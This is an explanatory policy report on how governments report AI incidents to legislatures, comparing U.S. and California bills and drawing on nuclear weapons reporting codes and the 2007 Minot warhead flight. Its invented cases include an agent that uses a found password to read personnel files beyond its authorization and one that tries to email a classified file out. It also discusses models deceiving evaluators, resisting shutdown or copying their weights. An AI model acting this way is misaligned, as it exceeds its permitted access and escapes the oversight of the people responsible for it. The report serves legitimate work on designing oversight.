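# Reporting Incidents and Unexpected AI Behavior in Government Programs to the Legislature

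## What an incident notice is and how it differs from a milestone notice

An incident notice is a message that a government body must send to its legislature when something unplanned happens in one of its programs. A milestone notice reports to the legislature that a program has reached, or will soon reach, a point defined in advance, such as a level of capability or a first use in the field. Either kind can apply to a government AI program, meaning any effort by a state body, or by contractors on its behalf, to develop or deploy AI, whether or not the work is secret.

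The US Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would require both milestone and incident notices. The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers at least 15 days before the Department of Defense first deploys a category of "high-consequence" AI application, such as AI that supports lethal targeting. A separate section would require notice to the same committees within 7 days after the Department learns of an AI incident. Incidents under the bill include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dangerous model behavior that nobody had disclosed to the Department.

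The bill, S. 4656, is not law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June 2026 without cosponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Senate committee's version of the defense bill includes a small part of it, a duty to give notice of attempts to steal or compromise the Department's AI models, according to her office's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026). In July the House passed a version with its own AI incident reporting program, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lawmakers were still circulating language for the final text in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). S. 4656 is still the better text to learn from because its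 two duties require the same department to notify the same committees, so most of the differences between them come from the kind of event.

### Foreseen events and discovered ones

The Department would choose when the 15-day notice under the U.S. Senate bill falls due, and by then it would have nearly all the required information in its approval file. An official no lower than an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must already have determined in writing that the application meets a list of requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, a record of known limitations and failure modes, and procedures for falling back if the system fails. The notice must then describe the application and its mission, summarize the testing, set out the safeguards, and identify the accountable human decision-makers.

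An incident notice can rest on much less information than a milestone notice. It must give the "approximate period" of the event and the "suspected means" of any compromise, and every item on the list is required only "to the extent known at the time of submission". The milestone list has no such qualifier, and it includes who is accountable, which the incident list omits. That omission may be sensible a week after discovery, when nobody may know who was accountable, but it also means the Department doesn't have to name its responsible officials when a deployment goes wrong, as it does when it announces one.

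Timing doesn't distinguish incident notices from milestone notices, because milestone notices can also come after the event. In extraordinary circumstances, S. 4656 lets the Secretary send the deployment notice up to 48 hours after the deployment, and several AI notices already in defense law also come after the fact. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense acts, describes a duty to tell Congress within 30 days when the Department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and briefings within 30 days after a team that assesses AI models reaches certain steps that Congress prescribed. These are all milestone notices because each reports a decision an official made or a task an official finished, which the official knew about on the day it happened.

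A missing milestone notice is also easier to detect than a missing incident notice. Congress required the Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. The Department had no duty to announce the committee, and by June 30 Basumallik and colleagues could find no public evidence of whether it existed. But anyone could ask about it, because the date was in the statute, and Senator Jim Banks had already written in March to request a briefing on the plans. Nobody can ask about an accident they have never heard of, so a year of unreported incidents looks the same from outside as a year without any.

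### Three invented cases

A contractor is building a model that finds software flaws for a military cyber unit. The program plan requires notice to the legislature once the model can break into a practice network of a given difficulty without help. In the scheduled March test, the model succeeds in eleven of twelve attempts, and the program office sends the notice it drafted in January. This is a milestone notice, which covers only events listed in advance. The 15-day clause of S. 4656 would not require it, because that clause applies to operational deployment, which the bill defines to exclude controlled testing.

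Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, sorts maintenance records at a military supply depot and is authorized to use only one database. One night it finds a stored password, logs in to a personnel system and reads several hundred files. An analyst notices the log entries nine days later. This is an incident because the agent broke an approved limit, even if the files were not sent anywhere. On the day the analyst finds the entries, they cannot tell whether the agent found the route by itself, an intruder steered it, or a technician set the permissions wrongly. The program manager who approved the permissions must decide whether to report the incident.

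In the remaining case, a linguist gives a translation model a document that happens to contain a block of source code. The model translates the text and then correctly explains how to exploit a flaw in the code. Nobody had tested it for this ability, because nobody expected a translation tool to have it. If the program's milestone list includes finding exploitable flaws, the program has reached a milestone. But the legislature also needs to know that this happened by accident, because it means the program's staff did not understand the system. Both notices are therefore due. A rule requiring notice 15 days in advance can't be met once the event is over, so the incident deadline has to apply.

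Cases like the translation model are probably too common for a drafter to ignore. Basumallik and colleagues give "rapid and sometimes unexpected jumps in capabilities and risks" as a reason for regular briefings to Congress on military AI. S. 4656 would classify such an event as an incident because it is a previously undisclosed concerning behavior, even though the translation model harmed no one and broke no limit. An incident notice can therefore cover events that are not incidents in the strict sense.

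### What follows for the drafter

A milestone duty can be written as a list alone, but an incident duty also needs a catch-all clause, because no list will cover every way an AI system can surprise the people who run it. A catch-all clause makes an event reportable because it is significant, even though it fits no listed type. The broadest one in S. 4656 covers any incident for which the Secretary determines that timely notice is necessary. The bill's milestone provisions are open-ended too, since they let the Secretary designate further categories of high-consequence application. The Secretary can do this for a whole class of systems before anything has gone wrong, whereas whoever applies the catch-all is judging a particular failure after it has happened and may have a stake in whether it is reported.

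The clock has to start at discovery, when someone responsible first knows of the event. At the depot, a seven-day clock that ran from the event would have expired two days before the analyst opened the log. The drawback of starting at discovery is that an office that never looks never starts its clock. A drafter could instead start the clock when the office *should* have known, but then every late report would become an argument about what a diligent office would have seen. S. 4656 uses actual discovery, but for concerning behavior the clock also starts when a contractor discovers something that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The contractor therefore cannot put off the report by calling the behavior unimportant.

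The first notice will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. A week after discovery, the depot program's staff may know which files the agent read but not why. If the law required a full account, officials would have a good reason to wait until they had one, which can take months. The bill instead requires them to report what happened "to the extent known" and to send updates as material information arrives. One objection is that hasty notices will produce so many false alarms that committees stop reading them. That concern is fair, but it seems better addressed by keeping first notices short and labeling guesses than by delaying them.

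The last difficulty is harder to draft around because the official who decides whether to report may be the one at fault, as at the depot. A deadline does not help if that official decides that there was no incident, but a statute can keep the decision from resting with one person. The U.S. Senate bill partly does this by requiring the Secretary to pass every contractor's report to six named offices, including the contracting officer, the Chief Information Officer and the head of Cyber Command. Burying a report would therefore require several offices to stay silent. The bill has no equivalent requirement for events that the Department discovers in its own operations, such as the one at the depot.

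### The reporting chain

A milestone notice takes few steps because the people who ran the test or approved the deployment also have the facts. An incident goes through six steps, often handled by different people.

1. *Event.* Something unplanned happens. It is an incident if it caused harm or broke an approved limit, and a near-miss if it caused no serious harm but could have done so under slightly different conditions. It is an anomaly if the system's behavior departed from what the program had documented or expected, whether or not harm was possible. The labels can overlap: the depot agent's log-on was an anomaly as well as an incident.
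2. *Discovery.* Someone responsible first knows of the event, perhaps long after it happened.
3. *Internal report.* That person tells a superior, or a contractor tells the agency. The report stays inside the executive branch.
4. *Categorization.* An official decides that the event is reportable and assigns it to a severity category, the class that fixes who hears of it and how fast.
5. *Incident notice.* The agency tells the legislature.
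6. *Follow-up.* The agency corrects and completes the first account, and the legislature asks questions, holds hearings or changes the law.

Reporting can fail at any step, and each failure needs its own remedy. A better list of reportable events doesn't help if no one discovers the event, and neither does better monitoring if the internal report goes no further than the program manager.

It also matters which step starts each deadline. S. 4656 gives a contractor 72 hours or 7 days from discovery to report an incident, depending on the type of event, and then gives the Department 7 days from receipt of the report to notify the committees. If everyone met the deadlines, the committees would hear of a contractor's incident at most 10 or 14 days after its discovery. The Department has to categorize the event within its 7 days. If its deadline instead ran from categorization, an official could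 delay the notice indefinitely by leaving the event uncategorized. The bill sets no deadline for follow-up.

### Who in Congress may read a classified notice

Many notices about military AI would be classified, so they would reach only a small number of people in Congress. S. 4656 would send its notices to the two Armed Services Committees. Notices of intelligence activities usually go to the two intelligence committees, but the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes two cases in which the executive branch may notify fewer members. For some covert operations, it may notify only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. For other particularly sensitive intelligence activities, it may by custom notify only those four committee members,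 known as the "Four Corners" or the "Gang of Four". The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) describes these notices as generally oral briefings.

Congressional rules limit which staff and members can see a classified notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, current rules allow each House member at most two personal staff with security clearances, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence material with extra controls. Senators also get two, plus one more if they sit on certain committees, and may ask their leaders for a waiver. Committee chairs decide which committee jobs carry a clearance. For members who do not sit on the committee that holds a notice, access depends on that committee's rules. House Armed Services commits to giving access to any House member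 who asks, subject to a need-to-know condition. The House intelligence committee may refuse or offer a briefing instead of the document, and it decides whether the member may take notes or bring cleared staff.

*A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, an older guide from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that congressional rules let the congressional office concerned judge who has a need to know, while the executive branch holds that this judgment belongs to the agency where the information originated. Under the executive branch's view, an agency that has had an AI incident would help to decide who may read about it. The few people who do read the notice will have access through a committee seat or a clearance, and may have no one with them who can interpret an AI agent's logs. A drafter can make the notice available to more people by requiring it to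 be unclassified, with a classified annex where necessary, as Congress did for reports of waivers of the autonomous weapons directive. The incident section of S. 4656 has no such requirement and leaves the handling of reports to procedures that the Secretary would write.

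## Defining which AI events must be reported

If an official can place an event outside the definition of a reportable event, they don't have to report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions now in use. Most of those written for policy, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, count only events that caused harm. Others also count events that could have caused harm but did not. Regardless of harm, a definition could also cover events in which the system broke an approved limit or departed from what the program had documented or expected.

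### Four tests for a reportable event

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines AI incidents by the harm that results, and intends its definition as a global benchmark. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI website, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

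A program can hardly deny that a soldier was injured or a vehicle wrecked, whatever its records show, but it can more easily dispute the cause. If a convoy commander relies on an AI summary that leaves out a collapsed bridge and a truck goes into the river, the program office can blame the commander for not checking the map. A definition that includes harm caused "indirectly" weakens that defense. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, goes further and accepts an "alleged" harm in which an AI system is merely "implicated". But a definition based on harm gives no early warning, because the legislature hears nothing until the harm has happened and never hears about a failed attempt to steal model weights.

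A definition based on approved limits would cover the depot agent that logged in to a personnel system, even if no one was harmed. It is also the easiest definition to check, because logs can show whether an agent opened a database not listed in its permissions. But it works only where someone wrote a limit. The translation model that explained a software flaw broke no rule, because nobody had thought to forbid it. Nor does a targeting aid that contributes to civilian deaths while running as authorized. The program manager who set the permissions is best placed to dispute a breach, by arguing that a loosely worded permission covered what the system did. A manager can also widen the limit after an awkward event, so that the next such event counts as normal operation.

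Whether an event counts as a near-miss depends on what would have happened under slightly different conditions. Because that is easy to dispute, an anxious analyst can call almost any event a near-miss, and a manager who trusts the safeguards can say that there has never been one. Even so, international aviation rules require investigation of near-misses, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

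An important choice is whether to count events that a safeguard stopped. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, includes events that were "successfully prevented", as *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), a U.S. House bill on private developers of powerful models, does nearly the opposite. In the text that its sponsor posted, the near-miss clause covers serious harm that was reasonably likely but failed to occur "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards, for example because a user lacked skill.

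Suppose an AI agent tries to email a classified file to an outside address and a filter blocks the message. The European definition would include this event. The near-miss clause of H.R. 9477 would not, because the filter worked, though another clause of the bill might still cover the agent's conduct. The narrower clause addresses a real concern by keeping out large numbers of routine blocks. NIS2 leaves near-miss reports voluntary, and the paper on European crisis management argues that making them mandatory would have required large investments and produced a low signal-to-noise ratio. But the narrower clause also leaves out cases where a single filter kept the file from leaving. A reasonable compromise would make a blocked event reportable when only one safeguard was left to stop it.

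The OECD's term "AI hazard" is broader than "near-miss". Under the definition quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), it covers both events and circumstances that could plausibly cause an AI incident. Model weights left on an unlocked server are therefore a hazard from the first day, even if nothing has happened to them. If the depot agent's log-on did no harm, it is a hazard in the OECD's terms but an incident under a law based on approved limits. This difference matters when comparing countries, because two with identical records could publish very different incident counts.

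The translation model's behavior meets the anomaly test, so staff can report it on the day of the event, before anyone has worked out what harm might follow. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a national reporting hub, opens with a similar case in which a laboratory finds that its model has a new dangerous capability and can tell the world, tell the government in confidence or quietly patch the model. An anomaly can also occur without an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor and a victim, so a form based on that assumption would give staff little room to describe a model that behaved unexpectedly on its own.

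The anomaly test misses any failure that the program predicted and documented, however severe. The people who wrote the expectations can also get around the test by saying they had expected the behavior all along, and only a document written earlier can prove them wrong.

### The House and Senate defense bills

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (H.R. 8800) would set up an incident reporting program inside the Department of Defense. In the subcommittee print of May 2026, which later versions may have changed, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

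- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- operates in a way that, "under reasonably foreseeable circumstances", could have led to significant unintended harm.

The list covers harm, breaches of limits and near-misses. The clause on degraded performance comes closest to a test for anomalies, but it applies only to systems that make performance worse.

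Suppose a logistics office asks a coding assistant to make a supply-forecasting model cheaper to retrain. The assistant devises a training method that nobody on the staff has seen before. The method cuts the cost by nine-tenths and also works on larger models. Nobody had predicted that the assistant could do this kind of research. The assistant caused no harm, stayed within its permissions and improved performance. To report the event as a near miss, an official would have to name a foreseeable way for cheaper forecasts to cause significant harm, and probably could not. The event therefore fits none of the four clauses, although the legislature may learn more from it about where the program is heading than from a dozen minor breaches.

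Section 1501 also requires reports of "covered AI vulnerabilities", which include exploitable weaknesses and systemic issues that could result in "unintended behavior". A broad reading of that definition might cover the training method, but an unexpected strength is not normally considered a vulnerability. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would create a voluntary program to collect "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws", has the same gap.

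The U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, covers the training method because it lists kinds of ability. Its definition of a covered incident includes "any materially concerning model behavior", with examples including materially increased capability for cyber offense and for automated research toward more powerful AI systems. An official could therefore report an ability in a listed field without finding a victim, a broken limit or a likely way for it to cause harm. The bill is weaker outside those fields. If the assistant had instead shown that it could use writing style to identify who wrote anonymous memos, someone would have to argue that this posed "a significant risk" to national security or to the Department's operations, personnel or systems.

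The clause applies only when the behavior "was not previously disclosed to the Department". That limit makes sense for a contractor's internal report, since there is little point in telling the customer what it already knows. It works less well as a trigger for notice to Congress. If the contractor mentioned the behavior in a briefing before signing the contract, it is not a covered incident, and the committees may never hear of it. And when the Department builds the model itself, it isn't clear what disclosure to the Department would mean, or whether a memo to the program manager would count.

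### Behavior seen only in testing

Test teams provoke bad AI behavior on purpose. A law that required reporting every instance would overwhelm the legislature and discourage rigorous testing, but tests are the best place to see dangerous behavior for the first time.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a law on private developers of the largest models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer therefore need not report a model that lies to its operators in a test designed to see whether it would, even if the model would clearly do the same in service.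 If the model told the same lie during an ordinary coding test, the developer might have to report it.

An earlier version of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York has since adopted California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

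SB 53 would be a poor model for a law on government programs for reasons besides testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two definitions of that phrase. Under one, people have lost control when they can no longer "reliably direct" a system, which could plausibly describe products already on sale. The other requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which could not plausibly describe those products. A program office would naturally prefer the second definition because it would have fewer events to report.

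H.R. 9477 would require developers to report any behavior that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access. It excludes such behavior only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The exclusion does not cover the bill's clauses on cyber and weapons capabilities, so a developer would have to report a dangerous capability of either kind even if it was found in a laboratory. The clause on models that try to copy out their own weights is less clear, because its final words, "outside of a testing environment", could describe where the behavior happens or where the weights would go.

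The three conditions are worth borrowing, but the developer decides whether the behavior is indicative and will be tempted to call the test artificial.

Neither defense bill exempts testing. Section 1501 covers incidents that arise from development and testing, but counts degraded performance only in real or realistic conditions. Read literally, S. 4656 would cover even deception that a test team deliberately provoked, if it was materially concerning and nobody had disclosed it before.

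The table below applies all four texts to three invented events. H.R. 9477 and SB 53 bind private developers, so their columns show what would happen if a legislature copied their wording into a law on government programs.

| Event | H.R. 8800, section 1501 | S. 4656 | H.R. 9477 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot agent uses a found password and reads personnel files | Reportable: outside guardrails | Reportable as unauthorized autonomous action, unless already disclosed | Reportable: unauthorized access | Not reportable: no injury and no deception |
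| Translation model explains how to exploit a software flaw | Arguable: a user could have misused the answer | Reportable if the added cyber ability is material and undisclosed | Reportable only if the ability could enable serious attacks | Not reportable |
| Coding assistant invents a better training method | Not reportable | Reportable if the added research ability is material and undisclosed | Doubtful: staff asked for the improvement, and the clause covers ability shown "when unprompted" | Not reportable |

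### Catch-all clauses

Section 1501 and SB 53 have no catch-all clause. S. 4656 has one that lets the Secretary of Defense treat an unlisted incident as covered. The Secretary can apply it to a strange event that has just happened, but only after learning of the event. The bill's deadlines for contractors apply to the listed types of incident, and a contractor can't know that an unlisted event is covered until the Secretary decides it is.

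H.R. 9477 lets the Secretary of Commerce add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" through rulemaking, which gives developers fair warning and lets the public see what the government has added. But a new rule applies only to later events, so the first unexpected event of a new kind would go unreported.

A drafter could avoid both problems by writing the catch-all as a duty with an objective test. For instance, an event might be reportable if a reasonable official would expect it to change the legislature's view of what the program can do or what could go wrong. S. 4656 already holds contractors to a reasonable-person test for vulnerabilities and concerning behavior. The usual objection is that staff cannot know in advance what such clauses cover, so cautious offices report everything and others report nothing. S. 4656 would reduce this uncertainty by requiring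 the Secretary to give contractors guidance with examples of covered incidents and factors for judging whether an incident is material. The Department's own staff should receive the same guidance. Even with examples, a reasonable official can't tell whether behavior is surprising without knowing what behavior was expected.

### The written baseline

Whether behavior was unexpected depends on what people believed beforehand, and memory is a poor record of that. Once a model has shown an ability, its developers can easily recall signs that pointed to it. An anomaly clause therefore needs a written baseline, which is a dated prediction of how the system will behave, completed before the test or deployment.

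Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes something close to this for private developers. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk, made up of specific claims with evidence for each. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim. This definition does not require harm, and an outsider can check an event against the document. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use, which is what a government program would need. The weakness is that the developer chooses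 the claims, so it can limit what counts as an incident by claiming very little.

S. 4656 would require only part of a baseline for judging whether an AI system's behavior is unexpected. Before a high-consequence application goes into operation, the Department would have to document its "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions", but not the extent of its capabilities. Because the record is due only at deployment, there would be no such record to compare with the system's behavior during development.

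A bad baseline can be worse than none, because it can let a program truthfully report surprising results as expected. "The model may show advanced capabilities in technical fields" is so vague that no result could contradict it. "The model will succeed in 5 to 95 percent of attempts" is precise, but the range is so wide that almost no result could fall outside it. A contractor could use the same tactic to meet the disclosure condition in S. 4656, since handing over fifty pages on everything a large model might conceivably do would arguably count as disclosing all of it.

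A usable entry includes the task, the model version, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, the number of test runs, the predicted success rate and the range of results that counts as expected. The test conditions matter as much as the prediction because, without them, a program with a startling result can argue that the test team used better tools than the prediction assumed. Someone outside the program should set a minimum list of tasks, since a program that chooses its own will probably leave out tasks that might embarrass it.

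An unexpected ability that the baseline does not mention should count as an anomaly if it falls in a listed field such as cyber offense or weapons design. The rule should not extend to every unmentioned ability, because a general-purpose model can do countless harmless things that nobody wrote down. The catch-all clause therefore has to cover surprises outside the listed fields.

### A predicted 10 percent and an observed 45 percent

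Suppose the baseline predicts that a model will break into a practice network in 10 percent of runs. The test team runs it 40 times, and it succeeds 18 times, or 45 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent and the runs were independent, 18 or more successes would occur by chance about once in 80 million such tests, so the prediction was wrong. Whether the program must report the result depends on the tolerance band, the range around the prediction that counts as expected.

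| Expected range in 40 runs | Is the 45% result reportable? | Chance of a notice if the true rate is 10%, as predicted | Chance of a notice if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | Yes | 18% | 98% |
| 0% to 30% | Yes | Less than 0.01% | 42% |
| 0% to 50% | No | Almost none | Less than 1% |

With the tight band, nearly one test in five would produce a notice even when the prediction was exactly right. A program with 200 such tests a year would send about 36 notices by chance alone, and committee staff would learn to skim them. The loosest band would miss a model that succeeds more than four times as often as predicted. The band that ends at 30 percent would catch the 45 percent result and almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss a tripling of the success rate more than half the time.

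More runs make the choice easier. In a test of 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent will succeed three or more times in about 7 percent of tests. In a test of 40 runs, it will succeed 12 or more times, the same 30 percent share, in about one of every 2,600 tests.

No single band width suits every task. For tasks where even a rare success would be serious, such as designing a pathogen, a band measured in percentage points is misleading. A rise from 0.1 percent to 2 percent is a twentyfold increase but would fall well inside a 20-point band. For such tasks, the baseline should state a ratio or make any success reportable. Some bands also need a lower limit, because a model that starts to fail a safety check it used to pass has departed from expectations.

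A legislature can detect padded prediction ranges without reading any classified results. If a program states that its ranges should contain 90 percent of results, about one result in ten should fall outside them. If that rate were accurate and the predictions were independent, the chance of no misses in 50 predictions would be about one in 200, so a program that reports such a record has probably set its ranges too wide. The law could require each program to report every year how many predictions it made and how many it missed.

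The baseline also has to stay fixed between notices. If a program rewrites its prediction after each test, a model's results can rise from 10 percent to 25, then 40, then 55 without requiring a notice, because each step is within a 20-point band. The law can prevent this by measuring each result against the last baseline the legislature has seen. That rule also helps with a question Sidhu and colleagues list as open, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. After the legislature has received notice of the 45 percent result, the program can treat further results near 45 percent as repeats and report them as a count.

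## Sorting events by severity, as nuclear weapons reporting does

An official has to assign each reportable event to a severity category. For nuclear weapons, the US military uses five code words, and an officer can choose among them in minutes. Under this scheme, people report very quickly, before they know what went wrong. Its weakness for a legislature is that the choice of code word can keep a report from leaving the service where the event happened.

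### The five code words

The U.S. Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024) defines the code words. Its companion manual, *Operational Reporting (OPREP)* (2018), sets deadlines for operational reports, the urgent messages that inform national leaders of what is happening. Separate, slower safety messages go to the Air Force Safety Center, which works to prevent repeat events.

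| Code word | What it covers | First operational report | First safety message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained event that could create a risk of war, such as an unauthorized missile launch | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Broken Arrow | An event with no risk of war that involves a detonation, a burning or jettisoned weapon, radioactive contamination or a public hazard | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
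| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Bent Spear | A lesser event, such as damage that the Energy Department must examine, arming without authorization, or something likely to cause a bad public reaction | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency below those levels, such as a weapon's exposure to lightning or a fault in a certified forklift | None under this code word | 5 days |

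The military ranks an "accident" (Broken Arrow) as more severe than an "incident" (Bent Spear), so a drafter who borrows text from these manuals should check what "incident" means in it.

Most of the upper categories depend on what someone at the scene can see, such as a weapon on fire, so people can report an event before they know its cause. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013) treats every nuclear weapon accident or incident as a hostile act until the FBI shows otherwise. It calls for the same notification process for accidents and attacks because notice almost always goes out before anyone can tell which it was.

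The line between Bent Spear and Dull Sword is less clear. An event can be a Bent Spear because it "could lead to" an accident, and a Dull Sword because it could adversely affect safety, so two honest officers could disagree about how to classify a damaged cable. Only events classified as Bent Spear or higher are reported urgently to national leaders.

The manuals also provide for events that do not fit the list well. If an event meets more than one rule, the command post must send the most urgent type of report. A commander can also report an event that meets no rule but seems significant enough. Under Dull Sword, the technical manual in effect serves as a written baseline. Staff must report a weapon whose status is abnormal or unknown if the manual gives no guidance, but they generally need not report a recognizable fault if the manual already explains how to diagnose and repair it.

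Under the U.S. Air Force safety manual, an investigator cannot lower an event's code word without the agreement of the Safety Center's weapons division, which is outside the unit. But investigators should raise a code word only when the event needs a time-critical response. If an event is classed too low and the danger passes, the safety record may never be corrected.

### From the flight line to the command center

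Suppose a fire breaks out under a parked bomber and reaches a nuclear weapon. This is a Broken Arrow. The first command post that knows of it must report it without waiting to find out whether another unit is preparing a report too. The wing commander approves the report's release, and the major command above the wing is not allowed to insist on checking it first.

By 2:15 a controller has to post the report in a secure chat room at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's round-the-clock watch center. One line is enough, and the U.S. Air Force operational manual forbids delaying the report to gather more facts. Higher headquarters should acknowledge it within five minutes. Broken Arrow, Nucflash and Empty Quiver reports go straight to the command center because they carry an extra label, Pinnacle, for events of national interest. A Bent Spear report has the same deadlines but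 not the label, and the manual doesn't expressly route it to the command center.

Officers at the center then hold a conference call. According to the Department of Defense accident manual, the call may include the White House Situation Room, the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. The center must also notify the Secretary of Defense.

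The fuller written report is due by 3:00. Its subject line gives the code word, the time and place of the event, and the rule that makes it reportable. The body has to state:

- whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final;
- the time and date of the event;
- the reporting unit;
- the service members involved, by rank, age and unit but not by name;
- who did what, when, where and how;
- the effect on the unit's mission, where the rule requires it;
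- when the unit expects to have the equipment back in service, if that applies;
- a person or office to contact, if there is one yet.

The unit may enter "unknown" for the people involved, and it should not quote witnesses or speculate about causes or responsibility. This makes the report fairer and also faster to send, since a commander who doesn't have to explain the incident has less to argue over first. The unit adds facts in follow-up reports and normally closes the series within seven days.

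The 5-minute and 15-minute limits run from the incident, not from its discovery. This is a poor model for AI programs because it works for a fire but not for an event that stays hidden.

### Congress is not on the lists

None of the notification lists in these manuals includes Congress, though officials could add a congressional office to the list for the conference call, which is open-ended.

The omission of Congress is at least fifty years old. The Department of Defense's *Notification Procedures for Accidents and Significant Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1976), also known as Instruction 7730.12, had one list of offices to notify of accidents and another for "significant incidents", roughly today's Bent Spears. Congress was on neither list. After an accident, the command center had to notify the Secretary of Defense, the White House Situation Room and more than a dozen other offices.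 Notice of a significant incident went to the military department concerned, then to the Joint Chiefs, and from there to a shorter list of assistant secretaries and technical agencies, which did not include the Secretary or the White House. The Secretary was due a written report on either kind of event, but only after the investigation.

Congress relied instead on a general duty. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Department of Defense to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" about the department's atomic energy work, but set no deadline for reporting accidents to the committee. The committee also made its own inspections.

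On January 17, 1966, a B-52 bomber collided with a refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell, one of them into the sea. The United States soon admitted that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, but it did not publicly confirm that one was missing until early March. When another B-52 crashed with four bombs near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the Pentagon announced it the next day, so members of Congress could read about it in the newspapers even if no one had briefed the Joint Committee. The 1954 Act set no deadline for notifying the committee, so the Department decided how quickly to do it. The committee could complain that it was badly informed, but it had no basis for calling a notice late.

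### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were aboard. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explains how it happened.

The Air Force was ferrying cruise missiles without their warheads. Each pylon held six missiles, and the aircraft carried one pylon under each wing. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiration dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work. The crew that opened the storage building worked from the old documents, which listed a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads.

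Four groups should have caught the mistake before takeoff. The storage building crew, the tow crew and the aircraft's crew chief did not check properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the last check failed because an officer from the flight crew inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to be the harmless one.

The Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* reports that the armed missiles had by then been on the aircraft at Minot without special guard for more than 15 hours. The flight took less than three hours. The bomber then stood on the ramp at Barksdale for another nine hours until a crew came to unload it and, following the procedure, found the warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* quotes an airman recalling that the five people present secured the area as best they could until security forces arrived.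 About 36 hours had passed since the missiles left the bunker.

The news then moved quickly up the chain of command. doc.surf's *2007 united states air force nuclear weapons incident*, a copy of a wiki article, states that the National Military Command Center received a Bent Spear report of the event and that the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, called Defense Secretary Robert Gates on August 31. The Los Angeles Times also describes a Bent Spear report that reached Gates and President Bush.

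Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst, asked Air Combat Command, which ran the bombers, for a list of all its Bent Spears and Dull Swords since 1992. The list contained no Bent Spears, he reports in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*. An officer told him off the record that the Air Force had never formally designated the Minot event because people didn't quite know what to call it.

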